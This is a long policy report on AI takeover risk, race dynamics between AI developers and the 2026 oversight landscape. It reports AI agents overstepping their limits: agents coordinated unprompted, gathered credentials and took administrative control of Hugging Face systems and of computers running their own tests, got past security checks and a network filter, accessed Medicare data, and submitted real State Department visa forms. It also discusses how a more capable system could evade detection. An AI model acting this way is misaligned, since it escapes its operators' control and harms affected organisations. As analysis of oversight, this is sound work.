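Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, discussed the Hugging Face case in lectures in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, he thinks the case followed nearly the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main difference was that the agents did not take two further steps, seeing people as obstacles and aiming to take over completely. Christiano puts the odds of a takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

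There is good evidence for the similarity. Without anyone telling them to, the agents found each other, divided up the work, gathered credentials and gained control of computers that ran their own tests. Some gave up their chance of completing their own task to get information for the others. Christiano's point that the agents did not see people as obstacles also fits what Wijk and colleagues found. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely and weakly about evading people.

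The missing steps are large, however. The agents were trying to pass a test, and one of the most active coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the test. Some of the agents that Hugging Face locked out noted that their access had stopped working and waited. An agent trying to take over would have had reasons to hide from people and prepare for being shut out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

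The case is therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of whether they would try to take power. It shows that agents can take many of the steps needed for a takeover while pursuing an ordinary goal, so developers cannot assume that only a power-seeking system would take them. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the case "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

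OpenAI cautions against generalising too far, mainly because the agents ran without its usual safeguards. This is a fair point about today's products, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would probably exist inside a laboratory before anyone released it. Laboratories also need to test models without some safeguards to find out what the models can do. Anthropic's tests went wrong because people misconfigured them, and people will presumably still make such mistakes when models are more capable.

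People did eventually contain the agents. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. But this success may not carry over to stronger systems, because these agents were easy to notice. They overloaded a server, set off alarms and described their plans in writing. A more capable system could make fewer of these mistakes, especially if it was trying to avoid detection. The human failures are more likely to recur, since a team can overlook a colleague's warning or misjudge an alarm no matter how intelligent the system is.

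The record also omits any undetected cases. The Medicare access happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became known after it, so anyone counting incidents in July would have missed it. Delays across all incidents are probably longer than those in the table, because the incidents that take longest to discover may not have been found yet.

Companies could estimate how many incidents they are missing by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 8 incidents, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, which suggests that it finds about half of all incidents, so its 10 imply a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about 6 are missing. This works only if the teams find incidents independently. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to find, as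 they would be if an agent were good at hiding what it did.

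## How competition between developers affects caution

Stopping a suspicious test delays a developer, and its rivals may use the delay to get ahead. How much this weakens caution depends on what the developer gains by continuing and on who suffers if something goes wrong.

### When it pays to start

Conitzer models a game in which two developers, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other. But each self-improvement process also causes an expected damage of d to each developer.

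The table gives developer A's payoff first and developer B's second. In the first three rows the damage adds up, so two processes do 2d of damage to each developer. In the last row, a second process adds no damage.

| Damage d | Both start | Only A starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | 0, 0 |
| 3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 | 0, 0 |
| 3/2 | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 | 0, 0 |
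| 3/2, no further damage | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a developer gains 1 by starting, and each start does damage d to both developers. If the damage adds up, starting changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − d, whatever the other does. If d is 1/4, both start, and both are better off than if neither had. If d is 3/4, each gains 1/4 by starting, but both end up at −1/2, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently, and it arises whenever d is between 1/2 and 1. If d is 3/2, starting hurts the developer that does it, so neither should start.

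Developers would therefore need a binding agreement only in the middle range. Above 1, each developer would only need to understand the danger.

That changes if two processes are no more dangerous than one, as would be the case if recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does. With d at 3/2, neither developer has a reason to start if the other holds back. But if B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/2 by holding back. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to start, and the developers could end up in the second, worse outcome even though they both know the danger.

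A's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks B is to start. Starting gives A −1/2 whatever B does, while holding back gives it an expected −3/2 times the probability that B starts. A therefore does better by starting if it thinks that probability is above one in three. If d were 10, the probability would have to be above 90 percent. Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, but a developer that is certain its rival will start has a reason to start too, however large the damage.

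Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. When d is 3/2, both outcomes remain stable as long as the second process adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

Conitzer compares the developers to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone, but if one lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suggests that the tenants could drift into this situation by getting used to tiny candles before the shops switched to large ones. AI developers have likewise got used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous systems. He thinks that people, like the tenants, should be able to coordinate on the safer outcome.

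The developers might also disagree about d. If one estimates d to be 1/2 and the other 3/2, the first expects to gain and starts. The second would have preferred that nobody started, but now has a reason to follow. The most optimistic developer can therefore lead the others to start.

Conitzer warns that a real developer may never face a single decision to start, unless people create one by agreeing on a clear line. He thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to say what the damage would be. A developer therefore can't use the game to decide what to do, but it shows that "they will do it anyway" is a good argument only if a second process adds little danger.

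### Trading safety for speed

A developer that goes ahead still has to decide how many precautions to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise.

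A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. The safety level then follows in five steps:

1. The teams are in the same position and choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning.
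2. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
3. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/µ.
4. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which costs it ε/n.
5. The gain and the cost balance at s = µ/(en). If that is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. The table gives the probability of disaster for other cases at µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

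| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when more teams compete, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can catch up only by dropping precautions, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind drops them to stay in front.

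Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

The finding that teams' knowledge of each other's progress can increase risk complicates outside monitoring, because Anthropic's competitors can also learn from an assessment like METR's how fast Anthropic is moving. But the model covers only how information affects the race. It leaves out reviewers who find faults, and rivals who need to check that the others are keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The model is a better argument against publishing exactly who is ahead than against publishing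 what went wrong in a safety test.

It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that one race settles everything. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes the competition as a marathon as well as a sprint, in which accidents and disruption count against the gains from AI. According to Jackson, even a modest advantage in managing risks could let a company or country that lost the sprint pull ahead later. This gives a developer a selfish reason to be careful, but only about accidents it would survive.

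### When a state joins the race

A government can pay for chips and power stations that a company could not afford, and it can classify the work. It can also reduce the number of teams by merging its country's laboratories. When no team knows its own or its rivals' ability, the safety level in the 2013 model depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as careful as two national projects with an enmity of 1, so merging five teams into two makes the race safer only if enmity rises less than 2.5-fold.

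Enmity between developers could well rise sharply if governments compete. A company that loses to a rival loses sales and staff, but a government that loses to a hostile one may fear for its country's independence.

Secrecy hides how close the race is, which usually makes teams safer in the model. But it would also shut out independent reviewers and leave each government guessing what the other was doing. In Conitzer's game with two stable outcomes, a wrong guess is enough to make a cautious developer start building.

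In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind such proposals. Supporters think AI as good as the best people in every cognitive field will soon be feasible, and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. They also think their country's safety depends on who controls it, and that a rival is already racing to build it or soon will be.

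If those assumptions hold, a single national project has two advantages. A government could protect one project better than five companies protect themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. The government would also need to convince only one management to halt the work.

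If a country had only one project to build a superintelligence, no domestic competitor could contradict a mistaken safety judgement, and the officials in charge might gain power that nobody else could check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a group in control of a superintelligence could misuse it even if it did exactly what the group wanted.

Their main objection is that racing does not serve even the national interest. They describe the supporters' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because it makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, since a rival could steal or sabotage the leading system, or the leader could lose control of it. With these values, racing is better than restraint only if the other side races too.

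The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the conclusion depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value is 4, the prisoner's dilemma returns, even if a mutual race is worth 1. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a lead would bring lasting dominance. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same speed would make it harder for the leader to stay in control.

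They also argue that no race to such AI was under way in July 2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving many strong models away. A national project meant to win the race could therefore start it. Government involvement has grown since then, so this part of their argument needs newer evidence.

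### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one state control of a superintelligence. They propose turning this threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

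The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives fully autonomous AI research as an example of what would justify sabotage.

Conitzer's game helps show when the threat of sabotage would deter a state. In the prisoner's dilemma with d = 3/4, if sabotage stops a project with probability q before it does any good or harm, the expected value of starting is (1 − q)/4. This is positive unless sabotage is certain to succeed, so to be deterred, a state must also lose something when its project fails. If it loses 1/2, the expected value of starting is negative once q exceeds 1/3.

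Hendrycks and Khoja quote a similar objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of sabotage may not persuade it to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending a project against sabotage would take resources away from research. A state might also choose safer methods if its rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones.

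Sabotage may not stop a project for long either. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the attack. Even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer obvious targets. They still see some value in delay because it would give people time to improve safety methods.

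A state would find it harder to know when to attack a rival's AI project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a state could attack a data centre that runs ordinary services, or miss a real breakthrough. Counting chips would not be enough to prevent these mistakes. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than comparable American ones.

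False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival crosses the line in one year out of 20, and an intelligence service detects 90 percent of crossings but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. About 68 percent of its alarms would be false, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, autonomous research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a threat can work without a precise red line, since countries avoid cyberattacks on American power grids without knowing exactly what would provoke retaliation. Inspections could later make the line clearer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute finds this circular, because a state would need a credible threat to obtain inspections and would need inspections to know when to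 carry out the threat.

The 2026 measurements support the critics on this point. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could not tell for certain whether research there had doubled in speed. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, while the company or its government tried to hide the answer.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He proposes that both promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each keeps up in AI and makes its own infrastructure harder to cripple. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

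Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete control, and his plan depends on this. If self-improvement accelerated sharply, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. Resilience against a foreign attack would also do little against a system that had escaped its own developers.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that much of this danger comes from the race, since a frightened government could resort to sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Discussing in advance what each side would tolerate might prevent some mistakes. But deterrence seems more useful for slowing large, visible projects than for detecting when AI-assisted research becomes autonomous.

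### The Manhattan Project as a test

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is one test of whether a state stops racing when its rival drops out. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. By 1942, Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one during the war, but the Allies did not know this. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had good evidence that no German bomb was coming.

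Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left the project at that point because his reason for joining no longer applied. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and others because it might save American lives in the war against Japan. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If his memory was right, the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the rival before Germany was out of the race.

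The history of the Manhattan Project supports two of the worries about a national AI project. The United States was racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had largely stopped trying, and secrecy on both sides helped hide this. When the German threat disappeared, the work continued for new reasons. But this is a single case, and momentum alone doesn't explain the decision to continue, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

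The project's secrecy also failed to preserve the American lead. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test. This fits the view of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that being first would bring lasting dominance, although a superintelligence might use a four-year lead far better than the United States could.

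AI development differs from the Manhattan Project in several ways. A bomb project has a clear goal, and a test shows whether it has succeeded. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that AI has no such endpoint, so there may be no obvious moment to declare the race over. The Manhattan Project also had a single customer, while AI companies compete for customers at home and would continue to do so even if every foreign programme closed.

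A bomb also has no goals of its own, so the United States did not risk losing control to its own weapon by winning the race. Before the first test, physicists seriously considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated from known physics that it would not. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a system that designs its own successors.

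## What company and government bodies can see and stop

People could control a system that designs its own successors only if somebody knew what it was doing and had the authority to stop it. Staff at the company that built it would usually know first. Governments learn about AI systems mostly from the companies, and few public bodies can order a company to stop training one. The table shows what the main bodies could see and stop in early December 2026.

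| Body | What it can learn | What it can order | How fast | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Anything their staff or monitoring systems notice | A stop to any training run, test or release | Within hours of a clear warning | Their board and investors |
| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | How OpenAI handles safety and security | A stop to a release | No fixed time | The foundation's board |
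| Embedded evaluators | The internal data a company lets them see | Nothing | Weeks to months | Their own organisation, on terms agreed with the company |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whether a company's controls work | Nothing | Companies agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 | The company that hires them |
| Super Intelligence Force | What companies report | Nothing by itself | Report due around 12 February 2027 | The president and his chief of staff |
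| Justice Department task force | Evidence that investigators gather | Nothing by itself, but prosecutors can bring cases | Usually months or years | The attorney general |
| European Commission | Company documents, incident reports and, if necessary, the model itself | Fixes, withdrawal from the EU market and fines | Reports within 2 to 15 days, orders later | EU courts and the European Parliament |
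| California | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Fines, through a court | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State voters and courts |
| New York, from January 2027 | Incident reports | Fines, through a court | Reports within 72 hours | State voters and courts |
| US-China dialogue | What each government chooses to share | Nothing | No public deadline for reports | The two presidents |

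Only company executives can stop a model within hours. In July, OpenAI's agents took nearly 13 hours to gain administrative control of Hugging Face's systems, so even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have come too late for officials to stop them. Reporting laws can still help officials punish carelessness and prevent similar incidents.

### Safety rules that companies write themselves

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a company should have in place before a model reaches them. The companies can rewrite these frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

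One reason for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But a promise that binds only a clear leader is weakest in a close race, when developers have the most reason to cut precautions. The promise is also hard to check, because Anthropic cannot see its rivals' unreleased models and most outsiders cannot see Anthropic's.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels such as High and Critical. The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which was responsible for much of this work. Other staff can run the same tests, so the tests may have continued. The risk is that the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous may now work in groups that also have to finish it.

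The Safety and Security Committee ranks above OpenAI's executives. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and Christiano is one of its members. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model. That power would have done little in the Hugging Face case, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

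In September 2026, OpenAI also introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). A company that reports on itself still decides what to look for and what counts as misaligned.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The table draws on the companies' own posts and on reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

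| Company | What came before | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its models' breaches of three organisations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, announced on 31 August |
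| OpenAI | An agent got past a network filter on 20 September | The affected run, then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The planned October release | No new date given |

In every case, the company decided to stop. No regulator ordered a pause or had to approve the restart. The pauses show that a leading developer can halt valuable work without its rivals doing the same, which is unrealistic according to some versions of the race argument. However, the pauses lasted only weeks, and most of them began only after agents had already broken out of their limits. OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of prevention, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had the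 model.

Outsiders could not check what had stopped or why. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites in the summer. By mid-November, less than two months after announcing the pause, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. OpenAI might have finished the new safeguards quickly, trained most of the model before the pause, or shortened the wait because of commercial pressure. The release date alone does not show which explanation is right.

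Anthropic then delayed pretraining of its next frontier model as a precaution, moving the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

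The delay applies to one training run, and Anthropic can keep using its existing models to speed up research. If researchers find better algorithms during the six weeks, the next model could be more capable than it would have been in November. A delay makes people safer only if safeguards improve more than capabilities do.

### Embedded evaluators and a speed limit

In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. By early December, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

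Embedded evaluators let outsiders learn much more, as METR's work at Anthropic showed, but they have no power to stop anything. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can tell the company, publish what the terms allow, or leave. Bank supervision in the United States is a possible model for a stronger version. The Federal Reserve assigns examiners full-time to the largest banks and can order a bank to change its practices, and a bank cannot end the arrangement by withdrawing an invitation.

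Amodei proposed something closer to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. He wants Congress to pass a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
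4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more powerful new model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block training or use when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up.

The waiting period would directly limit how many generations of AI recursive self-improvement could produce in a year. If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast the research becomes. A 60-day wait allows six. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26. A wait does not limit the size of each improvement, though, so a company could make fewer but larger ones.

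The 2026 incidents suggest that a 14-day wait is short. OpenAI took about that long to notice that its agents were sending each other messages, and much longer to learn of the Medicare access. A 90-day wait would have covered both. People could find problems sooner if they spent the waiting period looking for them.

A waiting period would also be hard to enforce. The company could keep using the older model for research, and an inspector would have to tell whether an engineer was using the new one to repair a billing system or to speed up training code. Embedded evaluators could help by reading logs, which is one reason the third and fourth elements belong together.

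Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some AI safety experts think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's older strategy of building frontier AI carefully so that rivals copy its good practices. He argues that staying near the frontier also pushes rivals to go faster, which isn't worth it if the practices they copy are inadequate.

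Amodei says that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. The record of his company, Anthropic, supports this. It dropped its pledge to pause and later chose to delay a model, and an outsider could not have relied on either decision in advance.

### The White House Accord

President Trump has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 he signed an order allowing companies to let the government review powerful models before release. PPC Land reported that a draft had proposed a 90-day window, which the signed order cut to 30 days after industry objected. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he said he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

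In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but did not publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026). Keeping the framework secret can stop developers from training models to pass its tests, but it also prevents the public from knowing which results would worry the government or how officials would respond.

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page agreement describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls on its models, an internal team tests whether the controls work, an outside auditor examines them, and an independent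 committee of the board receives the results.

The layers of oversight would be useful if the reviewers at each layer could contradict those below them. An auditor who mainly reads the internal team's report will miss most of what that team missed. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems might lose the contract.

The Accord adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump calls it "morally binding". Basu writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the deal for the companies is to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

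Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates. CNA carried the details of the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
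| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to judge, because journalists and officials can ask in January whether each company has an auditor. However, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so until the standards are ready, an auditor can report what a company does but has no agreed minimum to compare it with. The companies also write the standards, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing a date.

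### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Other members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as external participants.

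The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It has 120 days from that date, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump and his chief of staff on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under the reported charter, the force will also consider whether the law should require companies to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

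Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the force asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on risk, including "model control and accountability". The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the Accord, but officials have not announced that the force will have any power to enforce it.

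Trump gave the force the job of ensuring that the United States keeps its lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force also has to assess the risks, and the two tasks can conflict. If officials found that an American model needed three more months of testing, they would have to recommend a delay that could shorten the lead.

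The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate commission, largely because critics thought promotion had weakened regulation. The Super Intelligence Force so far coordinates and does not regulate, so the comparison applies mainly to any agency Congress might create next.

The force's first case shows how much it depends on the companies. An Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form, but when the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it in October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department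 processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

The force's leaders responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately, and put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. For now, a company that does not report an incident breaks none of the force's rules, and officials might never learn of it.

On 16 October, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around the operator's limits on its task or the measures meant to ensure human oversight. A hacked agent that follows an attacker's orders does not count. The agencies also defined near misses,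 and advised companies to start or resume a training run only when their leadership is satisfied with a risk assessment.

The definition would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face and the visa forms. Near misses also matter, because they are more common than disasters and people can learn from them. In aviation, for example, pilots report dangerous situations that end without an accident. But the practices don't require anyone to report anything.

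### Prosecutors, the Pentagon and Congress

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes six functions. The task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases, prevents overlaps, recommends priorities and deals with the Super Intelligence Force. It also takes over an earlier AI task force and writes guidance on prosecutions and company compliance. Two senior officials chair it for the attorney general, and the FBI and the National Security Division take part.

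Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the department can obtain subpoenas and take companies to court. But it can do so only when it suspects a breach of existing law, and no federal law prohibits training a model that nobody can control. The memorandum is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Bracewell also expects a new notification process to slow investigations, since prosecutors may have to tell the task force when they open a case and before they bring charges.

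The task force could also reduce oversight, because it has taken over the earlier AI task force's job of challenging state AI laws that the administration considered an obstacle to American dominance. The same officials may therefore help prosecute AI companies and sue the states that regulate them.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, part of an annual defence law, created a Pentagon committee whose work relates more directly to control. The committee must meet at least every three months. Its work includes studying how people could override AI through technical or policy controls, and the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI. The deputy secretary of defence must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee focuses on military AI, so it would not oversee training at private companies.

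Federal legislation has stalled, but Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill on the risks of AI. Trump has ruled out federal regulation and could veto such a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

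Self-regulation with some official backing may come sooner. Vinh Nguyen, the former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organisation. He sets out the idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his model. That industry body supervises American stockbrokers, and Clayton oversaw it in his earlier job.

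Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves by their own definition. The financial body has thousands of members and a board that includes public representatives, so no small group of firms can easily control it. He wants the AI version to admit government laboratories, public-interest groups and companies that use frontier AI. To be as effective, it would also need the power to put an expelled member out of business, as the financial body can do to brokers, but nobody has proposed giving six AI companies that power over each other.

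### Laws with penalties

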